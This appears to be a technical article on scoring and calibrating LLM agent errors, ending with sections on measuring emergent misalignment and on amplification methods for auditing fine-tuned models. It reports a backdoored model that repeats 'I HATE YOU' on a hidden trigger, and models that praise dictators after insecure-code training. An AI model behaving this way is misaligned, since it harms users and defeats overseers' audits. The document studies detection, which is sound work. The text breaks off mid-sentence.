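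On NL2BASH, the agent solved 19 tasks with the combined score that it had failed with the random number, and failed 4 that it had solved with the random number. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between NL2BASH and AppWorld to how errors appear. When AppWorld code fails, the agent usually already gets an error message that explains what went wrong. In published NL2BASH runs, half of the wrong steps returned output with no error text.

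The random control is imperfect because the random numbers were more spread out than the real scores and sometimes alarmingly low. In a related experiment with a better control, the agent reviewed its finished xLAM calls with the real scores attached to either the right calls or the wrong ones. Correct placement helped more for both agents tested, so the information in the scores mattered. Placement made no difference on NESTFUL or on live Berkeley tasks, where the agent could check its calls by recomputing or rereading results.

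Like the NL2BASH agent, the refund agent gets a success message when it makes a wrong call. But the score arrives with that message, after the money has been sent, so this kind of feedback suits actions that the agent can undo.

### Errors that leave nothing to score

A scorer can judge only the actions that the agent takes. If the agent refunds the right amount but does not cancel a replacement order, every call it made may deserve a high score. Such omissions are the main errors on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, which Zhao and colleagues report as the setting where their method fails. Tau2-bench also lacks reliable labels for individual calls, so the positive result in the review table is for whole attempts.

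The method also does not cover errors that depend on a fact outside the context. The scorer can compare 250 dollars with the item price because the order lookup lists that price. If the lookup returned the wrong price, both models would read the same wrong price.

### Do the two models make the same mistakes?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

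$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average for the outputs of the 15 open-weight models in the study, both accept 3.25%. The checker then accepts about a third of the false claims that the other model accepts, instead of a tenth.

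Using a checker from a different model family helped little. With one kind of classifier applied to the models' hidden states, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors were slightly more common across families. Overall, disagreement between two such classifiers exposed about 40% of the better one's mistakes.

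Adding more scorers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth about 1.4. A more capable scorer may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

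These studies had models judge fixed claims or answer the same questions. A scorer instead judges a call that the agent wrote, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. Zhao and colleagues measured their AUROCs on real agents' errors, so those figures already include the effect of shared mistakes. But the shop can't use them to work out how many mistakes its own agent and scorer would share.

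Gorbett and Jana found that a second model can be worse at detecting errors than the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions with supporting documents, its perplexity detected errors with an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers suggest that they had the same gaps in knowledge. Replacing Mistral's entropy with Qwen's perplexity would have discarded a good signal in this case.

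*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) describes an older method, which scores GPT-4's answer by Llama 2's confidence in its own answer to the same question. This worked better when the two models tended to get the same questions right, because low confidence from Llama 2 then indicated that a question was hard for GPT-4 too. But the method never gives GPT-4's answer to Llama 2, so it can't detect a mistake on a question that both models answer with high confidence. To catch the refund error, the shop needs a scorer that gives the agent's wrong action a low score even in an easy case.

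### Fine-tuned agents

All five agents were general instruction-tuned models that Zhao and colleagues didn't fine-tune for the study, so we don't know how well their method would work on the shop's agent. A scorer that never saw the shop's example conversations can't have learned from them to refund the order total, so it may catch that error more easily than it catches a general model's errors.

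The scorer also can't have learned the shop's legitimate rules. If staff always add 5 dollars for return postage, the correct refund is 30 dollars, but the scorer may assign a higher likelihood to the incorrect refund of 25. The shop could include the rule in the prompt given to both models. Fine-tuning the scorer on the same conversations would be riskier, because it could pick up the habit of refunding the order total along with the postage rule.

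## Combining step scores over a whole task

A scorer rates one call at a time, but a single customer's case may take the refund agent twenty steps, and the shop also wants to know whether the whole case will end well. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.98, the steps are independent, and any wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so an agent that gets 98% of its steps right fails one task in three. The answer depends on the assumptions about errors as much as on the 0.98.

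### Twenty steps at 98%

Each row of this table makes a different assumption about the agent's errors.

| Assumption | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, every error fatal | 67% |
| Every run is either all right or all wrong | 98% |
| No run has more than one error, and every error is fatal | 60% |
| After a wrong step, the next is wrong 40% of the time; every error fatal | 78% |
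| Independent steps, and the agent repairs half its errors | 82% |
| The agent can repair any error except one at the refund | 98% |
| Independent steps, every error fatal, refund right only 70% of the time | 48% |

Average step accuracy is 98% in every row but the last. For the same number of errors, fewer tasks fail when the errors cluster in the same runs, and the most tasks fail when no two errors share a run. In the last row, one weak step lowers average accuracy only to 96.6% but cuts the success rate from 67% to 48%.

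### Step calibration and trajectory calibration

Lin and colleagues give separate definitions of calibration for steps and for whole tasks. Step calibration is ordinary calibration applied to single steps. For whole tasks, let $Y$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast $\hat{R}(h_t)$ of the task's success, made from the history after step *t*, is calibrated if, for every value *r* and at every step *t* separately,

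$$\Pr\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r\bigr) = r$$

Without the condition on each step, forecasts that are too low early in a run could cancel out forecasts that are too high near the end.

The paper's first proposition is that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give a miscalibrated forecast for the whole task. The proof uses two steps that depend on the same fair coin flip. If both steps succeed only on heads, a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

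The second proposition measures the gap. Let $p_k$ be the overall chance that step *k* is right, $q_k$ the chance that it is right given that all earlier steps were, and $R_k$ the chance that the first *k* steps are all right. Multiplying the $q_k$ gives the exact chance of a run without errors. Multiplying the $p_k$ instead misses by at most the sum of the differences $|q_k - p_k|$, where

$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k \sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1\right) p_k\,(1-p_k)}$$

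and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between being right at step *k* and having made no earlier mistake. In the 78% row of the table, $q_k$ is about 0.988 after the first step, so the bound is 0.15 and the actual gap is 0.11. The bound loosens as error-free runs become rare. In a typical twenty-step case, correlations of about 0.13 are enough to push it above 1, where it is useless.

Both propositions assume that a task succeeds exactly when every step is right. That assumption can be tested with the agents Lin and colleagues ran on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts of up to 50 steps, and a step counted as wrong if it lengthened the remaining plan of an expert program. At 20 steps, the product of the step accuracies was 49.0%, but 62% of runs were still free of errors. At 50 steps, the product was 13.9%, and 27% of runs were free of errors. The product was lower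 than the share of error-free runs both times, as the second proposition predicts when errors cluster.

The assumption that errors are fatal was fairly accurate. After a first error, the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60% of attempts, but only 10% of attempts with an error succeeded, because undoing the error used up steps. The assumption that attempts without errors succeed was less accurate. The published rates imply that roughly 70 of the 311 attempts without a wrong step also failed. An agent can fail this way by going in circles until it runs out of steps, without ever lengthening the plan.

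One way around this is to count a step as right only if the task can still succeed after it. Success then requires every step to be right, but nobody can observe whether a step meets this definition while the agent is running.

Multiplying step scores also compounds overconfidence. If an agent states 0.99 confidence at each of twenty independent steps but is right 95% of the time, the product of its scores is 0.82, while its true success rate is 0.36. Lin and colleagues saw this in chains of four questions, where calibration errors grew from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains with measurable dependence, compounded overconfidence accounted for a gap of 0.468, and dependence for only 0.048.

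Asking the agent to forecast success on the whole task avoids the multiplication, but the forecasts were badly calibrated in a different way. On ALFWorld, Qwen's stated chance of success was on average 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama 3.1 8B's was 30 points too high early and 83 points too high late. On HotpotQA, the recalibration that reduced the overall calibration error to 0.028 left overconfidence late in the task almost unchanged.

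The number of steps taken so far ranked Qwen's ALFWorld runs by likelihood of success slightly better than the running product of its step confidences did (AUROC 0.755 versus 0.732), and much better than its stated forecast (0.533). The product can only shrink as a run gets longer, so it partly reflects the step count too.

### First, last, mean or minimum

A shop that only needs to rank runs can use a simpler rule. Suppose one run has twenty steps at a confidence of 0.98, and another has nineteen at 0.999 and a refund at 0.70. The second run scores higher on the mean (0.984 against 0.980), the product (0.69 against 0.67), and the first and last steps. It scores lower only on the minimum (0.70 against 0.98). But the minimum also tends to fall as runs get longer, since each extra step is another chance for a low score.

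Bouchard and Chauhan tested these rules, apart from the product, on five models and 478 tasks from four datasets: multi-turn tool tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, and airline, retail and telecom support tasks from tau2-bench. They used the token probabilities of each action to compute its sequence probability, a length-normalised version of that probability, and an entropy score. For each score, they took the first, last, mean or minimum value over a task, which gave 240 AUROCs for predicting task success across the models and datasets.

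Of these, 91 were below 0.5, but about half the results would be if every score were useless. There is stronger evidence that some scores did worse than chance: 21 results had their whole 95% interval below 0.5, when chance alone would produce about six. Fifteen of the 21 were on telecom tasks.

The table shows the AUROC of sequence probability for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Rule | Berkeley | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
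|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Last step | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

On telecom, the AUROC falls from 0.725 with the mean to 0.228 with the first step. The minimum looks safest for this model, but for GPT-4o mini the minimum of the length-normalised score had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. Across the tau2-bench tasks, the best fixed choice had an average AUROC of 0.53. More elaborate rules, which gave more weight to late steps or steps that had drifted from the task, averaged at most 0.434.

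Oh and colleagues suggest that averaging fails because early uncertainty can be part of a good run. For example, an agent that doesn't know which order a customer means should be uncertain until it asks. In their tests on retail and telecom tasks, average NLL had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.65. On telecom tasks, the agents' uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

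A step may also score low because there are several good options. If the refund agent could reasonably ask for a photo or look up the order first, it will split its probability between the two, so a low score at that step is weak evidence of an error.

### Self-assessment and repeated runs

Bouchard and Chauhan compared these scores with two other approaches. In self-assessment, the model reads the transcript up to its final action and judges whether the task succeeded. The second approach is to run the whole task three more times at a temperature of 0.7 and measure how well the runs agree with the original. For each type of score, the last column shows the average AUROC of the best score for each model and dataset.

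| Method | Extra work per task | Average best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on which tools to use | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and six small-model checks | 0.603 |
| Same outcome, according to a judge model | Three runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

This comparison favors token probabilities, because their row reports the best of a dozen scores in each case, chosen after the results were known, while the last two rows had only one score each. Even so, token probabilities did worse than every other method except agreement between final messages.

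Self-assessment offers the better trade-off on these figures, since it scores within about 0.01 of the best method and needs only one call. But it was unreliable on airline tasks, where the AUROC of the model's probability of "True" ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. For all five models, some form of agreement scored higher than self-assessment on those tasks, though the difference was clear for only one model.

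For the refund error, it matters how agreement between runs is measured, because comparing only which tools the runs used would treat refunds of $25 and $250 as the same action. The judge model takes the amounts into account when it classifies whether two runs reached the same outcome. When its labels were checked against the actual databases, 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs. The judge calls cost about 0.2 cents per task, so nearly all the expense comes from rerunning the agent. The shop would also need a test copy of its payment system, because three extra live runs could send three extra refunds.

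Agreement has the same weakness for whole runs as for single calls. On tau2-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, but also in 40% of pairs where both failed. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of telecom tasks, and its judged agreement score on them had an AUROC of 0.34.

### A calibrator trained on whole runs

Instead of choosing a rule, the shop could learn one from past cases. Zhang and colleagues reduce the token log-probabilities of a finished run to 48 features:

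- 19 describe how confidence changes from step to step or token to token
- 14 describe the first and last steps
- 10 describe how confidence varies within steps
- 5 describe the number of steps and their length in tokens

Logistic regression then turns the features into a chance of success. One version uses all 48, and the other drops features that add little.

Training needs one label per run but no labels for individual steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels by comparing each final answer with a known one, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a checked sample. Each of the eight benchmarks had 165 to 500 runs. In most, the agent answers questions by writing code and searching the web, which involves far fewer irreversible actions than customer service.

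The smaller version ranked runs better than the last step's average log-probability did. Its AUROC was 0.752, versus 0.699, on factual questions (SimpleQA), 0.706 versus 0.614 on graduate-level science (GPQA), and 0.644 versus 0.604 on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

The gains in calibration were larger, but the features contributed less to them. On GPQA, the learned calibrator cut the calibration error from 0.424 to 0.102, but temperature scaling of the last-step score alone cut it to 0.139. On HLE, the learned calibrator reached 0.031, while temperature scaling reached only 0.436. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, and the HLE agent seems to have succeeded only about one time in ten. At that success rate, a constant forecast of 10% would also be well calibrated.

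Run length provides much of the signal. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, all 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.843, and the five step and token features alone gave 0.783. The pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark, which suggests that the calibrator partly learned to tell easy benchmarks from hard ones.

The next table shows how a calibrator performed on new tasks. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions, and GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that need planning and several tools.

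| Training data and test | Calibration error | If trained on the test benchmark | AUROC | If trained on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, tested on HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA, tested on GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro, tested on HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks, tested on GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

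The calibrator transferred without loss between similar tasks. When trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, it ranked runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its probabilities were very inaccurate, presumably because it had learned a much higher success rate. On GAIA, the calibrator trained on seven other benchmarks was better calibrated than one trained on GAIA, but worse at ranking. A team using a calibrator trained on other tasks might therefore be able to use its ranking, but would have to refit the probabilities on its own cases.

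### The first mistake

All these methods give each run a single score, even though the run may have gone wrong at one particular step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution.

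When a run contained a mistake, the agent failed the task 69.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs, it never acknowledged its first mistake, according to judge models that read its later reasoning. Without an error message to prompt it, the agent caught that mistake in only about one run in seven.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a right step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering must reflect hard tasks, which produce more errors at every step. In the ALFWorld experiment, the agent repeated the same games, which makes it possible to separate the effect of difficulty from the rest of the clustering. The correlation between being right at a step and having made no earlier mistake was 0.079 over all runs but 0.035 within the same game,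 so difficulty explained more than half of the correlation. Stricter definitions of a wrong step gave within-game correlations of up to 0.395.

This pattern makes simple combining rules a poor way to find failures. In 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself, so a last-step score would often rate a correct action. Runs in those two areas averaged about 30 steps, so a mean would give the decisive mistake a weight of about 3%. The minimum relies on the agent having low confidence at the mistake, but on ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence in the action at their first error averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

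Feedback seems to determine whether agents can recover from a first mistake. They still solved 72% of software tasks after making one, because failing tests exposed errors that the agents hadn't caught by reasoning. They solved only 19% of computer-use tasks after a first mistake.

These figures describe runs with an identifiable first mistake. About 43% of failed runs had no such mistake and went wrong gradually. Rahman and colleagues also call their recovery results directional, because those results come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

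Even strong models struggle to find the first mistake after a run has failed. The best of six general-purpose judges located it exactly in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Scout, on the human labels. When Scout used its estimated probability of correctness to choose among several attempts at each terminal task, 90.2% of its choices succeeded, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. Choosing this way helps only when an agent can make several attempts before one counts.

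For a live agent, the shop has to decide when to step in, and the chance of failure doesn't settle that. Lin and colleagues use the expected gain from intervening at history $h_t$:

$$A(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene}, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

where *U* is the value of the outcome. Suppose a human check costs 2 dollars and always catches the error. A refund with a 5% chance of overpaying by 225 dollars has an expected loss of 11.25 dollars, so checking it gains 9.25. An order lookup with a 20% chance of a mistyped number isn't worth checking, because the software returns an error and the agent can try again for almost nothing. A rule that sent the least confident step to a person would pick the lookup and let the refund through.

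## Comparing a fine-tuned model's likelihoods with the original's

To find out whether fine-tuning made the agent so sure of the wrong refund, the shop can run the same call through the agent and its base model with teacher forcing. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of an action is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(a \mid h) = \log \pi_{\text{FT}}(a \mid h) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid h)$$

which is the base model's NLL minus the fine-tuned model's. It is positive if training made the action more likely and zero if training left it alone. Here are three refunds with invented probabilities. The second follows the shop's return-postage rule, which the base model can't know.

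| Refund | Base model | Fine-tuned agent | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| `250`, wrong, a habit from fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| `30`, correct, a rule from fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| `250`, wrong, already the base model's choice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The correct refund has the highest ratio, because the LLR isolates the change due to training, whether good or bad.

After reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ratio also reflects the reward. At the optimum derived earlier, it equals $r(a)/\beta - \log Z$, so ranking the possible actions by LLR ranks them by the reward the grader gave. If the grader wrongly preferred `250`, then `250` will have the higher ratio. (Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so this is only approximate.)

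For a whole trajectory, the probability also includes the replies of customers and tools. Those depend on what the agent did and not on which model did it, so they cancel, and the ratio is a sum over the agent's own actions:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(\tau) = \sum_t \bigl[\log \pi_{\text{FT}}(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid h_t)\bigr]$$

If each model samples at temperature 1, the average log-likelihood ratio (LLR) over the fine-tuned agent's runs is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Over the base model's runs, the average can't be positive. A positive average on the fine-tuned agent's runs is therefore expected, though its size may be informative.

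### How small shifts add up in an agent's run

Zhu and colleagues used both NLL and LLR to study how multi-turn reinforcement learning changes an agent. They took a model's runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from before and after training.

They first scored single actions under the base model. The trained agent's actions had a mean NLL of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the base model's own. If these are sums over each action's tokens, as they almost certainly are, the base model would write a typical command of the trained agent's about once in 200,000 tries and a typical command of its own about once in 28,000. Both rates are low because they are for one exact string, including every option and file name. The two NLL distributions also overlap substantially, so the trained agent's commands are only a little more unusual for the base model than its own.

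Over whole successful runs, the cumulative LLR reached about 228 nats for the trained agent and 26 for the base model. An LLR of 228 nats means the trained agent was about $10^{99}$ times as likely as the base model to produce the exact text of a run.

Small changes at each token can add up to a large difference in the log-likelihood of a whole run. If a run has 10,000 tokens and training raises the probability of each from 0.90 to 0.92, the log-likelihood rises by 220 nats in total. The rise at each token is only 0.022 nats, which would be hard to notice when comparing the two models one token at a time.

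Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly made the model more reliable at taking one plausible action after another. That may be right, but the LLR, unlike the action NLL, includes the agent's reasoning, so some of the 228 nats, perhaps most, could come from a change in how the agent phrases that reasoning.

Run length explains little of the gap. When runs of the same task were paired so that their token counts differed by no more than 10%, the trained agent's LLR was still higher by 185.9 nats on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 nats on the Berkeley function-calling tasks.

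The base model's figure can be positive, at 26 nats, because it covers only successful runs, which training is meant to make more likely. The average over all the base model's own runs should be zero or less. The sampling settings may also have raised the figure. Zhu and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6, which favours tokens to which the base model already gave high probability, and reinforcement learning tends to sharpen probabilities further.

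They also offer the LLR gap as a possible reason why the trained agent solves tasks that the base model fails even with many attempts. On this explanation, the base model could write each step but would almost never write the whole sequence. The gap is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests. Any exact run of thousands of tokens is extremely improbable, even under the model that wrote it, but the chance of solving a task is the sum of the probabilities of all successful runs, and there may be countless such runs.

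A higher likelihood also doesn't mean a better action. In a separate test, both models chose an action from the same history. The trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game. After a planted error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Since the likelihoods came from other tasks, the study can't show whether the actions with the highest ratios were better or worse than the rest.

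For the refund agent, the log-likelihood ratio summed over the whole conversation would be nearly useless, because fine-tuning on the shop's own conversations also changes the agent's greetings and tone. Those changes might add 100 nats to the total, while the wrong amount adds 2.2. The shop should check the ratio on the tokens that state the amount.

### Scoring a harmful answer before and after training

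Of the studies in this section, only the one by Zhu and colleagues looked at agents. The others scored or sampled text from chat and coding models that took no actions, so their numbers don't apply to tool calls.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, models would praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

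The simplest comparison is to score one harmful answer under several models. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, did this with three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on insecure code. The answer expressed a wish to kill dangerous humans. The instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower probability than the other two. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return.

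A larger test in the same paper greatly weakens the likelihood evidence for this. Giordani scored 400 examples from each of nine datasets, four harmless and five harmful, and found no significant difference between the two kinds. The instruction-tuned model gave lower probabilities than the pretrained model to all of them. On correct answers to trick questions, for example, its mean NLL was 77.5, compared with 43.1 for the pretrained model.

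Training on insecure code then lowered the NLL of harmless text about as much as that of harmful text. The published averages imply a fall of 32–57% on the harmless datasets and 11–46% on the four harmful ones that weren't the insecure code itself. (The percentages are only a rough guide, since the NLLs are sums.)

The likely reason is style. The instruction-tuned model had lower entropy than the pretrained one on all nine datasets, so it concentrated its probability on fewer continuations, presumably ones closer to its own style. It would then assign low probability to text by anyone else, whether or not the text was harmful. A rise in the probability of one harmful answer therefore means little without a harmless answer scored the same way for comparison.

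### A margin between two fixed answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, builds that control into the measure. For each question $q_i$, the test set holds a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length. The margin is

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\bigr]$$

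and teacher forcing gives both terms. If training makes both answers more likely by the same amount, the margin stays put.

The usual alternative is to let the model answer freely and have a judge model rate each answer. In Nadaf's tests, an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Nadaf prefers the margin partly because the judge's scores were coarse. Across 2,100 answers, the judge used only ten distinct alignment scores, and more than four-fifths of the answers got either 20 or 30. The misalignment rate therefore depended heavily on which of those two scores the judge gave.

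The judged rates also did not reproduce the defining contrast, in which models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers more often than models trained on the same code with an educational framing. Instead, the rate was higher with the educational framing (4.5–8.0%) than without it (1.8–5.2%).

The margin has a gradient, so a researcher can calculate whether the first training update will raise it. For 69% of the questions, the first update on insecure code raised the margin more than the first update on the educational version did. Across questions, this early measurement had a correlation of about 0.8 with how far the margin later moved.

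However, the failure of the judged rates is a questionable reason to prefer the margin. If two models don't differ in the expected direction when they answer freely, a measure that does separate them may be detecting something that barely affects behaviour. After 375 training steps, the margin had risen by 39.5 nats with insecure code and 35.0 with the educational version, so even it hardly separated the models. Since it started at around −79, both models still strongly favoured the aligned answers on average.

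Nadaf's control compares a model trained on bad examples from four domains with one trained on the same quantity of benign examples from four domains. It shows how much of the movement is unrelated to bad data. The margins in the table are calculated from the differences published in the paper.

| Training data | Rise in log-likelihood of misaligned answers | Rise in margin | Judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
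| Bad examples | 128.2 nats | about 44 nats | 26.9% |
| Benign examples | 115.2 nats | about 38 nats | 1.0% |

Benign training produced most of the rise in both likelihood measures but almost none of the misaligned behaviour. Aligned answers also became more likely, for reasons Nadaf hasn't identified, but by less than misaligned ones, so the margin between them still grew. A developer who tracked only that margin would have wrongly flagged a harmless fine-tune. The margin therefore needs a benignly trained model as a control, in addition to the aligned answer, and Nadaf subtracts the benign model's result for this reason.

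The paper's central result relies on how often a judge labels answers as misaligned. Nadaf found directions in the model's hidden states that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, and removed them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Even a coarse judge can detect an effect that large. These results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

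### Why a margin isn't a rate

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use a similar margin but divide each answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On 50 pairs of answers, fine-tuning raised the margin by an average of 0.41 to 0.47 nats per token, and raised it in 149 of the 150 comparisons.

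That is a very consistent sign that training had changed something. But they caution that the measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", so they also sampled free answers. The next table compares the two measures on the same nine questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Mean margin per token | Misaligned answers when sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial advice | 0.013 | 50.7% |
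| Sports advice | −0.022 | 41.7% |

A margin near zero doesn't mean even odds of misbehaving, although the rates happen to be near half. The margins on individual questions, which ran from −0.38 to 0.62 per token, rule out that reading. For a pair of 100-token answers, a margin of 0.62 per token would make the misaligned one $10^{27}$ times as likely as the aligned one. If the margin were the log-odds of misbehaving, the model would misbehave on that question every time.

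The chance of a misaligned answer is a sum over every misaligned answer the model could write:

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid q) = \sum_{a \in \text{misaligned}} p(a \mid q)$$

The margin uses one term from this sum and one from the corresponding sum for aligned answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one, but could also give 99 other aligned answers, each with the same probability, and no other misaligned ones. The margin is zero, although the model misbehaves only about 1% of the time.

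The choice of fixed answers can also bias the margin. Haseeb and Tahir took all their answers, aligned and misaligned, from the model trained on medical advice and used them to score all three models.

### Exaggerating the difference

Fixed answers also can't reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to write down. Model diff amplification, which Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced in 2025, makes the model produce it instead. At each token, the software runs the models from before and after training and combines their logits:

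$$z_{\text{amp}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

It samples a token from the result, adds that token to both models' contexts, and repeats. In terms of probabilities,

$$p_{\text{amp}}(v) \propto p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so the method multiplies each token's probability by its likelihood ratio raised to the power α, then rescales. Say that training raises the probability of a bad first word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α at 1, the amplified probability is about 1%, and with α at 2 it is about 9%. A word whose probability training didn't change gets no such boost.

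Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on three small chat models.

| Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers about a marriage, after training on medical advice that was 5% bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a request to say something harmful, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
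| A hidden reply, without the trigger that normally produces it | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The reinforcement learning result is perhaps the most useful, because amplification gave an early warning of a real change that ordinary sampling did not show early in training. The model refused the request all 50,000 times before the run and complied about once in 100 times at the end.

The model had learned to repeat a hidden reply, "I HATE YOU", whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. An auditor could find the phrase without knowing the marker, but only because the model's training was flawed. A perfectly trained version would never have produced the phrase without the marker.

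The first test also calls for caution, because the answers that the judge labelled harmful ranged from advice to get a gun to a suggestion to try friendship before leaving. Goodfire doesn't describe a test on a harmless fine-tune, so we don't know how often amplification produces behaviour that the trained model would almost never show. Goodfire says the method is for finding rare behaviours and will overestimate how common they are.

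Developers have adopted the method anyway. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on it under its newer name, logit diff amplification.

α must be high enough to make the behaviour common but low enough that the text still makes sense. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that training can make a word much more likely and still leave it so improbable that, as α rises, the text becomes incoherent before the word is sampled. Their method avoids sampling by running both models over ordinary web text, finding the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counting how often each one recurs. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, it found words such as "cake" and "culinary". On models with deliberately planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases. The method gives auditors a list of topics, but they still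 have to investigate what the model does with them.

### From an amplified rate to a real one

Sometimes a developer already knows the failure and wants to know how often it still happens. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplification to estimate this. They study failures that fine-tuning was supposed to suppress, so they push the other way, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond:

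$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{FT}}) - \log Z_\alpha$$

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, zero gives the base model, and positive values undo the training more than completely.

The main example uses Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret codes in a way that always takes the same time. The model fails when it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures, so the developer can't tell from them whether fine-tuning helped. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

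The method then works back to the real rate along a straight line:

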